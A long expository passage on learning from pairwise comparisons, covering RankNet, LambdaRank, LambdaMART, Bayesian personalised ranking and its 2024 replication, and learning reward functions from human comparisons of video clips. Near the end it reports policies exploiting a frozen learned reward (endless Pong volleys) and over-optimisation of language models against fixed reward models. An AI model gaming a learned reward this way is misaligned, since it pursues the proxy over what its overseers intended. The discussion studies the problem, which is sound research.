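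RankProp also produced a linear net, so comparing it with linear RankNet comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method. The difference is 0.017, and the intervals overlap slightly. All four rival systems learned from single pages, and the researchers left a comparison with RankBoost for another paper. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence for learning from pairs, but it doesn't show that the logistic loss is better than other pairwise losses.

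NDCG scores near 0.5 can understate how well a system ranked pages, because only about 1% of the test pages had a grade. A system's score fell if it put a good but ungraded page first.

Microsoft used RankNet in its search engine. According to *RankNet*, a retrospective on the company's website, the previous system needed several days and a cluster of computers to train a ranking model, while RankNet needed a couple of hours on one machine and gave better results.

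### Mistakes at rank 500 and at rank 1

The main criticism of RankNet is that it treats a wrongly ordered pair near rank 500 the same as one at the top of the list, although few people look beyond the first page of results. Burges gives the example of a list with relevant pages in first and fifteenth place and 13 irrelevant pages between them. Moving the first page down three places and the other up five reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 13 to 11, but it also lowers NDCG from 0.77 to 0.44 and leaves three irrelevant results at the top.

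RankNet's training encourages such trades. The relevant page in fifteenth place receives an upward push from each of the 13 irrelevant pages above it, and each push is at least 0.5 because the order is wrong. A relevant page in second place, below one irrelevant page, receives only one such push. Training therefore uses most of the network's capacity to raise pages from far down the list.

*Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) adds that correcting one pair can put another in the wrong order. If the right order is a, b, c, d and the model has put c above b, raising b's score may also move it above a. This is less serious for RankNet than it sounds, because the loss on the pair a and b pushes b's score down harder as it approaches a's.

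Gradient descent cannot train RankNet directly on NDCG, because NDCG depends only on the order of the pages. It jumps when two pages change places and is flat otherwise, so there is no slope to follow. At first, the researchers trained RankNet on pairs, measured NDCG on separate queries after each pass through the data, and kept the version that scored highest.

### LambdaRank

In 2006, Burges and colleagues proposed LambdaRank, which relies on the fact that training uses only the slopes of a cost function and never the cost itself. One can therefore sort the pages by their current scores and decide directly how hard to push each one. The researchers tried ten rules and kept the one that did best on a set of validation queries. For a pair in which page i is the more relevant, the push is

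λ = (1 − σ(s_i − s_j)) × |ΔNDCG|

The first factor is RankNet's push, and ΔNDCG is the change in NDCG if the two pages swapped places. For the same pair of grades, swapping ranks 1 and 2 changes NDCG about 10,000 times as much as swapping ranks 500 and 501. If NDCG counts only the first 15 positions, the second swap has no effect.

On web data with 10,000 test queries, a linear LambdaRank net did about as well as a two-layer RankNet when the measure covered most of the first ten results. On 400 queries from a company's internal search, LambdaRank's average was higher at every cut-off, but the difference was not statistically significant.

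The same paper describes a faster way to train RankNet itself. The program adds up all the pushes on a page before adjusting the network, so it does the slow calculation once per page instead of once per pair. Training became 5.1 times faster for the linear net and 8.0 times faster for the two-layer net.

Nothing guarantees that LambdaRank's pushes lead to the best NDCG, or that they are the slopes of any single cost function. Yue and Burges, in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*, tested the first point by changing the weights of a trained LambdaRank net one at a time. NDCG, averaged over thousands of queries, was highest very close to the trained values. Burges also describes a stricter test that changes all the weights at once in a random direction. If NDCG falls in all of 459 random directions, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions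 improve it. Both tests check only small changes, so a very different set of weights might still be better.

Yue and Burges also tried to estimate the slope of NDCG directly, by making small random changes to the weights and measuring the effect. The resulting linear net reached an NDCG of 0.677 on the web data, compared with 0.707 for LambdaRank. NDCG had too many small jumps for this method to work well, even when averaged over 10,000 queries.

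LambdaRank keeps the logistic function but loses the statistical meaning it had for Zermelo. It multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight that changes whenever the order changes, so the final scores don't maximise the likelihood of any fixed model, and σ(s_i − s_j) need not match how often page i is better than page j. This is reasonable for a search engine, which uses only the order of the pages.

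### LambdaMART

LambdaMART applies the same pushes to decision trees instead of a neural network. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a page's features, such as whether the title contains more than two query words, and outputs a number. LambdaMART adds the numbers from many trees to get the page's score.

The program first calculates the total push on every page under the current scores. It then builds a small tree to predict these pushes from the features, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the scores. It sorts the pages again, recalculates the pushes and builds the next tree. LambdaRank adjusts all the network's weights after each query, but LambdaMART fits each tree to the pages of every query. A new tree may therefore make the results worse for some queries if it improves them overall.

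A combination of LambdaMART models won the main track of a 2010 Yahoo competition, for which 1,055 teams had registered. By 2015, according to Microsoft, its search engine Bing ranked pages with boosted trees, the family of models that includes LambdaMART. LambdaMART's success doesn't show how much the pushes contributed, because it also switched from neural nets to boosted trees. Microsoft's researchers had already found that boosted trees trained simply to predict the five grades did better than LambdaRank's neural nets. Burges concluded that fast training, which allows more experiments and more data, probably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

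### Pairwise losses in search today

LambdaMART remains a standard method for ranking items described by numerical features. XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees, bases its default ranking objective on it. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) describes an entry in a search competition whose queries are vague recollections of something the user can't name. The team trained a LambdaMART model on five features, including two scores from other search methods and the page's view count. They also tried a large language model for the same step.

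Many language models rank search results without computing a score for each page. *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (2025) describes systems that take the query and a group of passages together and output the passages' labels in ranked order. If the list is too long to process at once, the system works through it in overlapping groups.

Some of these systems still use the pairwise logistic loss. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes one called First, which ranks passages without writing out the whole order. Before a language model writes the first label, it assigns a score to every possible label, and First sorts the passages by these scores. Its training combines the usual language-model loss with a logistic loss on the difference between two passages' scores. This is the same kind of comparison as in RankNet, but a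 much larger network computes the scores.

Other systems keep LambdaRank's emphasis on the top of the list without using pairs. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) trains a language model to write the correct order and gives each passage's label a weight of 1 + 1/log₂(p + 1), where p is the passage's rank and the second term is the discount from NDCG. An error on the first passage counts twice as much as an error on ordinary text, and one on the fifteenth counts 1.25 times as much.

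*ConFit v3* (2026), which describes a system for matching job applicants with vacancies, tests rewarding a language model for improving NDCG. The reward is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, so raising NDCG from 0.5 to 0.75 when a perfect list would score 1 earns a reward of 0.5. Reinforcement learning trains the model by trying several orders and making the better ones more likely. This requires only the value of NDCG for each order, not its slope, so the jumps in NDCG that led to LambdaRank are no longer an obstacle.

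## Bayesian personalised ranking: recommending from clicks and purchases, 2009

An online shop knows what each customer bought, but not what the customer considered and rejected. Researchers call records of clicks, views and purchases implicit feedback, because a system logs them without asking anyone for an opinion. RankNet could learn from bad pages because judges had graded some pages as poor, but a shop has only positive examples. An item missing from a customer's history may be one the customer dislikes or one they would buy next month.

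The usual remedy was to train a model to output 1 for every item a customer had bought and 0 for every other item. In *BPR*, first presented at a conference in 2009, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) pointed out that a model flexible enough to fit those targets exactly would give 0 to every item it might recommend, and so could not rank them. Models trained this way worked only because regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, kept them from fitting the zeros too closely. The researchers proposed learning from pairs of items instead, and called their method Bayesian personalised ranking, or BPR.

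### Comparisons that nobody made

If a customer bought item i but not item j, BPR assumes that the customer prefers i to j. It assumes nothing about which of two bought items, or which of two unbought items, the customer prefers. Suppose a shop sells five items and a customer has bought two. BPR assumes that the customer prefers each of those two to each of the other three, which gives six comparisons. The shop still needs to predict the customer's preference in each of the three pairs of unbought items.

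BPR ranks each item a customer bought above every item the customer did not buy, whether or not the customer saw it. Joachims had been more cautious with clicks on search results, comparing a clicked result only with those that the user had probably seen and skipped.

BPR's pairs improve on targets of zero because they allow any order among the items a customer hasn't bought, whereas targets of zero require those items to score the same. But the pairs alone don't determine that order. If every customer's score for every item were fitted independently, each unbought item would be compared with the same purchases, and the data would give no reason to rank one above another. BPR can recommend items only because its scores share parameters across customers.

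### The likelihood and the prior

Let x_ui be the latent score of item i for customer u. The model is

P(u prefers i to j) = σ(x_ui − x_uj)

For any single customer, this is the Bradley–Terry model, but each customer has a separate set of scores, so two customers can rank the same items in opposite orders.

Rendle and colleagues assume that customers act independently and that each comparison is independent of the others. The likelihood is then a product with one factor σ(x_ui − x_uj) for every customer u, purchase i and unbought item j. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of parameters given the data is proportional to this likelihood times the prior, which is the probability of the parameters before any data. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v for each parameter θ, and its logarithm is −θ²/(2v) plus a constant. Taking the logarithm of the whole product gives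 the criterion that BPR maximises:

Σ log σ(x_ui − x_uj) − λ Σ θ², with λ = 1/(2v)

The first sum is the negative of the pairwise logistic loss, which RankNet also uses when the target is 1. A purchased item never loses to an unbought one, which creates the same problem as the unbeaten chess player. The second sum solves it by penalising extreme parameters. This penalty comes from the prior, the only Bayesian part of the method, which looks for the single most probable set of parameters.

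The paper cites RankNet as earlier work on ranking by gradient descent, but does not cite Bradley and Terry. It introduces the logistic function as a definition and gives no reason for choosing it over other link functions. Any influence from the statistics of paired comparisons is therefore indirect.

### A vector for every customer and every item

One of the shops in the experiments, Rossmann, had 10,000 customers and 4,000 items, which makes 40 million scores to estimate from 426,612 purchases. Matrix factorisation reduces the number of unknowns by giving each customer a short list of numbers, w_u, and each item another list of the same length, h_i. The score is the sum of their products:

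x_ui = w_u1 h_i1 + w_u2 h_i2 + … + w_uk h_ik

With k = 8, the 14,000 lists contain 112,000 numbers, which produce all 40 million scores. One position in the lists might come to separate baby products from cosmetics, for example, but nobody assigns the positions meanings in advance. Rendle and colleagues also applied BPR to a different scoring rule, which adds up learned similarities between an item and the customer's earlier purchases.

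Rossmann's purchases yield up to 1.69 billion comparisons, too many to go through for every step. The program therefore draws one triple (u, i, j) at random, adjusts the parameters, and draws again. Taking the customers one after another worked much less well, because long runs of steps then concerned the same customer and the same purchase. If d is the gap x_ui − x_uj and α is the step size, the update for each parameter is

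θ ← θ + α[(1 − σ(d)) ∂d/∂θ − λθ]

where λ has absorbed a factor of 2. The published algorithm has +λθ at the end, which would drive the parameters away from zero. The mistake seems to come from two others. The paper's gradient has the wrong sign on its first term, and the paper then subtracts this gradient although the criterion is one to maximise. The two errors cancel for the first term and leave the second one reversed.

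Suppose k is 2, α is 0.1 and λ is 0.01. The customer bought item i, but item j's score is currently 0.1 higher, so d is −0.1, σ(d) is 0.475 and the push is 0.525. The customer's list moves in the direction of item i's list minus item j's. Item i's list moves in the direction of the customer's list, and item j's moves in the opposite direction.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's list | (1, 0.5) | (1.009, 0.468) |
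| List of item i, bought | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.652, 0.226) |
| List of item j, not bought | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.347, 0.773) |
| Score of i | 0.700 | 0.764 |
| Score of j | 0.800 | 0.712 |

The step also changes other customers' scores. A second customer, whose list is (1, 0.4) and who bought neither item, had scores of 0.68 for i and 0.72 for j. After the update these are 0.74 and 0.66, so the shop would now recommend item i to that customer.

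### The 2009 experiments and their yardstick

Rendle and colleagues measured success by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For one customer, AUC is the share of all pairs of a chosen and an unchosen item in which the model ranks the chosen item higher. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC counts 1 for each correct pair and 0 for each wrong one. Gradient methods can't optimise this step function because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so BPR replaces it with log σ(d). AUC gives every customer the same weight, whereas in BPR a customer who bought 100 of 4,000 items contributes almost ten times as many comparisons as one who bought 10.

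The second data set was a sample of 565,738 ratings that 10,000 Netflix users had given to 5,000 films. The researchers kept only the fact that a user had rated a film, not the number of stars, so even a one-star film counted as preferred to every film the user hadn't rated. For each user they removed one purchase or rating at random, trained on the rest, and checked how high the missing item ranked. They did this ten times with new random splits, tuning the settings only in the first round.

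BPR did best on both data sets. The fairest comparison is with weighted least squares, which uses the same kind of lists of numbers but trains them towards ones and zeros, with less weight on the zeros. On Netflix, BPR with 8 dimensions matched weighted least squares with 128. Both methods compute scores in the same way, so the difference must come from the training method.

However, BPR approximates AUC, which is a poor measure of quality at the top of the list. With 4,000 items, an AUC of 0.95 means that about 200 items outrank the one the customer bought, but a shop might display only ten. Ranking the Netflix films for all users by popularity in the test data gave an AUC of 0.879. The personalised methods beat this ranking, which is the best possible one common to all users, but much of a high AUC on these data reflects popularity.

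### The replication of 2024

BPR became a standard baseline, and many papers reported that a new method had beaten it. In *Revisiting BPR*, Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) counted 6,624 citations by May 2024 and asked whether those papers had used a faithful implementation. The original implementation is in C#, but most researchers in the field work in Python and rely on other people's implementations.

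Implementations of the method differed in ways that papers seldom mentioned. The 2009 method used separate penalties for customers, purchased items and unbought items, but most libraries used one shared penalty. Some added a constant for each item. Two popular libraries, LightFM and RecBole, replaced plain gradient descent with optimisers that adapt the size of each step. A third, Implicit, drew unbought items according to their popularity.

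On the Netflix data, Cornac, Elliot and the team's own version came close to the original program's performance. The team then tuned several libraries on larger data sets and measured NDCG over the first 100 results instead of AUC.

| Method | MovieLens films | Million Song Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 0.191 | 0.058 |
| BPR in RecBole | 0.179 | 0.012 |
| BPR in LightFM | 0.184 | 0.058 |
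| BPR in Implicit | 0.288 | 0.257 |
| BPR in Cornac | 0.369 | 0.311 |
| BPR, the team's version | 0.401 | 0.329 |
| Mult-VAE, a neural network | 0.416 | 0.297 |
| EASE, a linear model | 0.422 | 0.391 |

The RecBole and LightFM versions of BPR did no better than a list of the most popular items. Researchers who used either library as a baseline could have reported a large improvement over BPR without beating a proper implementation of it. The team's version beat Mult-VAE on songs by about 10%, though EASE did better than the team's version on both data sets. When the team trained on earlier data and tested on later data, which is closer to real use, its BPR beat both Mult-VAE and EASE on Yelp reviews and roughly tied with them on films.

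No single setting explained the gains. The three separate penalties from 2009 gave the best result on films (0.388, against 0.351 with no penalty) but one of the worst on songs. Plain gradient descent beat the newer optimisers when both sampled unbought items uniformly. The team suspects that a random unbought item is usually easy to rank below a bought one and so produces only a small gradient, and that an optimiser that averages recent gradients then reacts too weakly to the occasional hard item.

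Two of BPR's creators later added adaptive sampling to deal with easy opponents. It more often selects opponents that are difficult for the current model. This raised the score on films from 0.388 to 0.401 and cut training from 350 passes through the data to 85. The strong results of 2024 are therefore partly due to an improved algorithm, and finding them required training more than 1,000 models.

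Said and Bellogín (2026) include this replication among the 50 papers they survey in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*. They note that weak baselines and poor tuning have repeatedly led to misleading conclusions about progress.

### One purchase counted thousands of times

The independence assumption cannot be true. A customer with a consistent ranking who prefers i to j and j to k must also prefer i to k, whereas three independent comparisons between equally liked items would form a cycle a quarter of the time. The assumption also inflates the evidence by treating one purchase at Rossmann, a single decision, as nearly 4,000 independent comparisons. This matters little for the order of a list, and tuning λ can partly compensate, but σ(x_ui − x_uj) is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a customer prefers i.

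Luce's choice rule offers another way to treat a purchase, as one choice from the whole catalogue:

P(u chooses i) = e^(x_ui) / Σ_j e^(x_uj)

The negative logarithm of this probability is the softmax loss, which equals BPR's loss when the catalogue has only two items. *From Pairwise to Ranking* (2024) also derives BPR as the two-item case of a loss for longer rankings.

The two losses differ most in how they treat unbought items that outscore the purchase. If one such item scores 3 points above the purchase and another 6 points above, BPR pushes them down with nearly equal force (0.953 and 0.998). The softmax loss pushes the second about 20 times as hard as the first, so it concentrates on the top of the list. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?*, give a theoretical reason to prefer the softmax loss, which is that minimising it exactly leads to the best order under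 discounted cumulative gain, the measure behind NDCG. But computing the exact loss requires scoring every item at every step, and versions that sample only a few items have this guarantee only in the limit of many samples.

The experimental results are less uniform than the theory. *Correct and Weight* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the losses on four data sets. The table gives NDCG over the first 20 results for matrix factorisation and XSimGCL, a model that also passes information between linked users and items.

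| Data set | Items | Factorisation, BPR | Factorisation, softmax | XSimGCL, BPR | XSimGCL, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1,200 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Electronic | 8,360 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Gowalla | 40,988 | 0.111 | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Book | 115,172 | 0.045 | 0.121 | 0.091 | 0.121 |

With simple factorisation, the softmax loss does much better than BPR on the two large catalogues and about the same on the small ones. The stronger model removes the gap on Gowalla and narrows it on Book. The softmax version also divided each score by the lengths of the two lists, which the BPR version did not. Every method used Adam, an optimiser that worked slightly less well for BPR than plain gradient descent in tests by Milogradskii and colleagues. The table is good evidence that the softmax version as a whole works better on large catalogues, but it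 doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the loss.

*NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025) reports smaller differences. A sampled softmax loss beat BPR on two of three data sets and scored slightly lower on the third. Weighted least squares, which had lost to BPR in 2009, now beat it on all three, with an NDCG of 0.280 against 0.212 on the film data. Tuning and the change of measure from AUC to NDCG may each explain part of this reversal.

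*On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that many models built on networks of users and items still train on the BPR loss, usually with extra terms.

### Unbought or unseen

*Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025) uses a softmax loss but keeps the most doubtful assumption of Bayesian personalised ranking, that every item without an interaction is a negative example. The customer may never have seen the item, may have bought it elsewhere or may be about to buy it. In the leave-one-out tests, the missing purchase counted as unbought during training, so the model learned to rank it below the customer's other purchases. The model could still succeed, because the item only had to rank high among the other unbought items.

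In *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback*, Damak, Khenissi and Nasraoui (2021) describe the problem, called exposure bias, in terms of two hidden events. A customer interacts with an item only if the customer sees it (exposure) and wants it (relevance). Suppose a shop shows item A to 80% of its customers, half of whom want it, and item B to 10%, of whom 80% want it. Then 40% of customers buy A and 8% buy B, so BPR's comparisons favour A, although more people would want B if they saw it.

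It usually favours popular items. Among customers who bought only one of two items, the majority always bought the more popular one. At Rossmann, where the average customer had made 43 purchases, an item with 1,000 buyers wins about ten comparisons for every one it loses. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) traces a distortion to the update, which keeps pulling customers' lists towards the items they bought. If the shop then gives more space to the items the model ranks highly, the next round of data will be even more lopsided.

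The standard correction, which Damak and colleagues take from earlier work, divides each interaction by the probability of exposure, called the propensity. In the example, 0.40/0.8 gives 0.5 for A and 0.08/0.1 gives 0.8 for B, which are the true shares of people who want them. Applied to BPR, each triple gets the weight

(Y_i/θ_i)(1 − Y_j/θ_j)

where Y is 1 if the customer interacted with the item and 0 otherwise, and θ here is the propensity. On average, and if the propensities are right, this recovers the loss that full knowledge of relevance would give. But a purchase with a propensity of 0.01 counts a hundredfold, so a few rare purchases can dominate the training. *DPR* (2023) names this high variance as a practical limit of such corrections.

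The propensities are also unknown, so Damak and colleagues estimate each item's propensity as the square root of its popularity relative to the most popular item. This attributes an item's high sales to exposure even when it sells well because it is good. They also keep BPR's usual triples, in which the customer never interacted with item j. The second factor is then always 1, so their correction gives more weight to purchases of less popular items but doesn't change how it treats unbought items.

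Testing a correction is difficult because ordinary test data have the same bias as the training data. On three such data sets, the correction lowered NDCG, for example from 0.332 to 0.320 on songs from Yahoo. The Yahoo data also include 5,400 people who each rated ten songs chosen at random, which removes the effect of exposure. On these ratings, the correction raised average precision over the first five songs, but only from 0.4710 to 0.4727. A weighting that favours items similar to a user's earlier choices, and does not correct for exposure, reached 0.4752. The random ratings show that an ordinary test can penalise a harmless correction, but they give little support to this one.

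*Cross Pairwise Ranking for Unbiased Item Recommendation* (2022) avoids estimating propensities by comparing two users at once. If user 1 chose item A but not B, and user 2 chose B but not A, the scores for the two choices made should add up to more than the scores for the two not made. Each item appears once on each side, so any constant added to an item's score for every user cancels out. The method is unbiased if the probability of exposure is a product of a factor for the user, a factor for the item and a power of the item's relevance to that user. However, general appeal also cancels out, so an item that almost everyone would like gets no credit for it.

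Yin and colleagues assume that an unknown fraction of the unbought items would appeal to the customer, and subtract an estimate of that fraction's contribution from the loss. They also reduce the influence of high-scoring unbought items, which the customer is most likely to buy later. Adaptive sampling does the opposite and picks these items more often as opponents, although gains have been reported for both methods. A high score for an unbought item may be a serious error by the model or a good recommendation, and purchase records alone don't show which. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) still treats the choice of opponents as an open problem.

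## Learning a reward from comparisons of video clips, 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs to behave in whatever way received the highest fitted score. RankNet and BPR, by contrast, use their scores to sort items that already exist.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each step its policy receives an observation, such as the positions of a robot's joints or the last few frames of a game, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number called the reward, such as the points just won. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that lead to more total reward over time, even if they bring none immediately. Usually a programmer writes the formula for the reward.

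For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation often lets the policy earn a high reward without doing what people wanted. Demonstrations can sometimes replace the formula, but people can't demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and an inhuman shape. Having a person reward the policy directly is impractical because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore had people judge less than 1% of the policy's experience, fitted a network to those judgments, and used its output as the reward.

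### Earlier work

Christiano and colleagues say that they follow "the same basic approach" as two earlier papers. One of these, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), describes a program that showed an expert one behaviour at a time and asked whether it beat the best one so far. The program represented each behaviour by the share of time it spent in various states, scored it by a weighted sum of these shares, and fitted the weights with Joachims's ranking support vector machine. It then searched for a new policy with a high expected score, allowing for uncertainty about the weights. In tests on two small problems, driving a car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, a formula gave the answers in place of a human expert. About 15 comparisons were enough to match a method that began with an expert's demonstration.

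The idea of maximising a score fitted to comparisons is older than 2017, and the practice of asking about short segments of behaviour came from a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. But according to *SP3O* (2026), many of the early methods worked only under restrictive conditions, such as a discrete set of states and actions or full knowledge of how the environment responds. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used deep networks for both the policy and the reward, and applied the method to Atari games without hand-made features.

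### The loop

Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward network predicts. The program cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program refits the reward network to the comparisons collected so far, and the policy trains on the updated rewards.

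In this method, the scores influence what the policy does next and therefore which clips people see, whereas Thurstone's offences stayed the same whatever scores they received.

Contractors judged most of the clips and took 3 to 5 seconds per pair. They had written instructions explaining the goal of each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the two were about equal, the clip in which its centre was higher. They had to play each game for five minutes before judging it.

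To find informative pairs of clips, the program trained three reward networks, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### A clip as the sum of its moments

The reward network gives a number r_t to each step t of a clip, based on the observation and the action at that step. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

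P = exp(Σ r_t in clip 1) / [exp(Σ r_t in clip 1) + exp(Σ r_t in clip 2)] = σ(Σ r_t in clip 1 − Σ r_t in clip 2)

If one clip has rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 for its three steps, and another has 0.1 for each of its three, the totals are 1.3 and 0.3. The gap is 1, so the first clip wins with probability 0.731.

Christiano and colleagues credit the formula to Bradley and Terry, describe it as a special case of the choice rule of Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, and compare the rewards to Elo ratings. They do not cite Thurstone, Zermelo, the ranking support vector machine, BPR or RankNet, although RankNet had already fitted a neural network with the same loss. Their only visible connection to learning to rank is through the method that Akrour and colleagues borrowed from Joachims.

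The new assumption is that a clip's value is the unweighted sum of its step rewards. People judge whole clips, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step, so the model has to divide each judgment among the steps. Training pushes the predicted reward up equally for every step of the winning clip and down equally for every step of the losing clip. One comparison therefore can't distinguish a robot's good stride from a stumble that follows it in the same clip. The network can learn the difference only from other comparisons, if stumbles occur more often in losing clips than good strides do.

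The comparisons may not determine how a clip's total reward is divided among its steps. Step rewards of 1, 1 and 1 give the same total as 0, 0 and 3, so both predict the same answers. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this ambiguity severely limits learning, because policies usually train on the values of single steps. They avoid it by training the policy on the values of whole segments. Asking people to judge single frames would also avoid the ambiguity, but Christiano and colleagues found on the robot tasks that this would take many more comparisons. Raters also needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip.

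The sum leaves out whatever happens after the clip ends. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues imagine two clips. One ends just before a speeding car hits a wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose scoring a clip by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available. In a delivery game they tested on Mechanical Turk, regret predicted people's choices better than the sum did. The problem may have been smaller in 2017, because the instructions told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip.

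A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), explains why the sum can work well even if people judge by regret. In that case, the network learns approximately how much worse each action is than the best one available. If the best action in every situation gets exactly zero, a policy that maximises these numbers is also optimal under the true reward. Such a reward is easy to learn from because it shows immediately whether an action was good. However, a fitted network only approximates it, and if the best actions don't get exactly zero, the policy that maximises the learned reward may not be optimal under the true one.

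### Ties, an arbitrary zero and careless answers

The loss gives each clip in a tie a target of one half, as in RankNet. The program drops pairs that the rater could not compare. Each of the three networks trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the final reward is the average of their normalised outputs. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

Comparisons can't determine where zero is, so normalisation sets the average reward to zero. But adding a constant to the reward of every step can change what the policy learns if episodes vary in length. Knox and colleagues give the example of a policy that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If a shift turns that loss into a gain of 1 point per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks because an ending can reveal what the task is. This also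 prevented the problem, since a constant adds the same total to every episode when all episodes have the same length.

The last adjustment deals with careless raters. The plain formula predicts that mistakes become extremely rare as the gap grows, to about 1 in 400 at a gap of 6. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make some mistakes however clear the choice is, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of the random answers favour each clip, so for a gap of d

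P = 0.9σ(d) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.9σ(d)

Because σ(d) lies between 0 and 1, the prediction stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The loss on a single comparison therefore can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0. The table shows what happens when a rater picks the clip that the network scores lower.

| Gap in favour of the other clip | Loss, plain formula | Push, plain formula | Loss, with random answers | Push, with random answers |
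|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 2.38 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 2.95 | 0.04 |

Under the plain formula, a mislabelled pair has a larger effect on the scores the more obvious the mistake is. With the extra term, it has almost no effect when the scores differ by 6, because rater error is then the more likely explanation. The term also keeps mistakes from compressing the scores. If raters mislabel one pair in 20 even when one clip is far better, the plain formula settles at a gap of 2.9 for all such pairs, while the adjusted formula allows the gap to keep growing. The drawback is that a correct label has just as little effect when the network is confidently wrong.

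Wrong answers remained a problem in later work. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used simulated raters to test a re-implementation of the 2017 method and a newer method, PEBBLE. Both often did poorly when the raters gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The paper's preference formula for these methods has no term for random answers, so the result doesn't show whether the term would have helped.

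### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the policy and used to measure success. With 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward, though the results were less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated answers based on the true reward to equally efficient. The exception was the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers were clearly better, apparently because raters were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

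With 1,400 simulated answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward makes learning easier by also rewarding behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. With simulated answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons, but it never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. With human raters, the policy failed to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, ordinary training rarely discovered by chance how to pass other cars. Training with human raters did better because they rewarded any progress towards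 passing.

These results are good evidence that comparisons can replace an existing reward. However, the robot rewards were simple functions of position and speed, and each result from human feedback comes from a single run. One of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the robot tasks.

The method was meant to teach behaviour for which no reward exists, so the only evidence of success is video of the behaviour. The researchers trained the Hopper robot to do backflips and land upright with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

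The human labor was also affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

The researchers also trained the network to predict each clip's true total reward, to test whether comparing clips worked better than scoring them. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely and made the totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

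### Frozen rewards and later work

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the policies did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. The answers in this test came from the true reward, so the failure wasn't due to careless raters. The network had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part in situations that the early comparisons did not cover. A similar problem, called over-optimisation, occurs when language models train against a fixed reward model.

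Continuing to ask people for comparisons corrects such errors as training exposes them, but the resulting reward may not work for other policies. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward network together, then froze the network and used it to train a new policy from scratch. On a simulated running robot, giving the first policy more training between rounds of comparisons made that policy better but the new one worse. The researchers suspect that most of the comparisons then showed good running, so the network had learned little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

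In a simpler world with two rooms, a single reward network sometimes gave mistakenly high rewards in the room that the first policy rarely entered, and some new policies went there. When the rewards of five networks were averaged, every new policy did at least as well as the first. All the comparisons in these experiments were simulated, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies may not work on larger problems.

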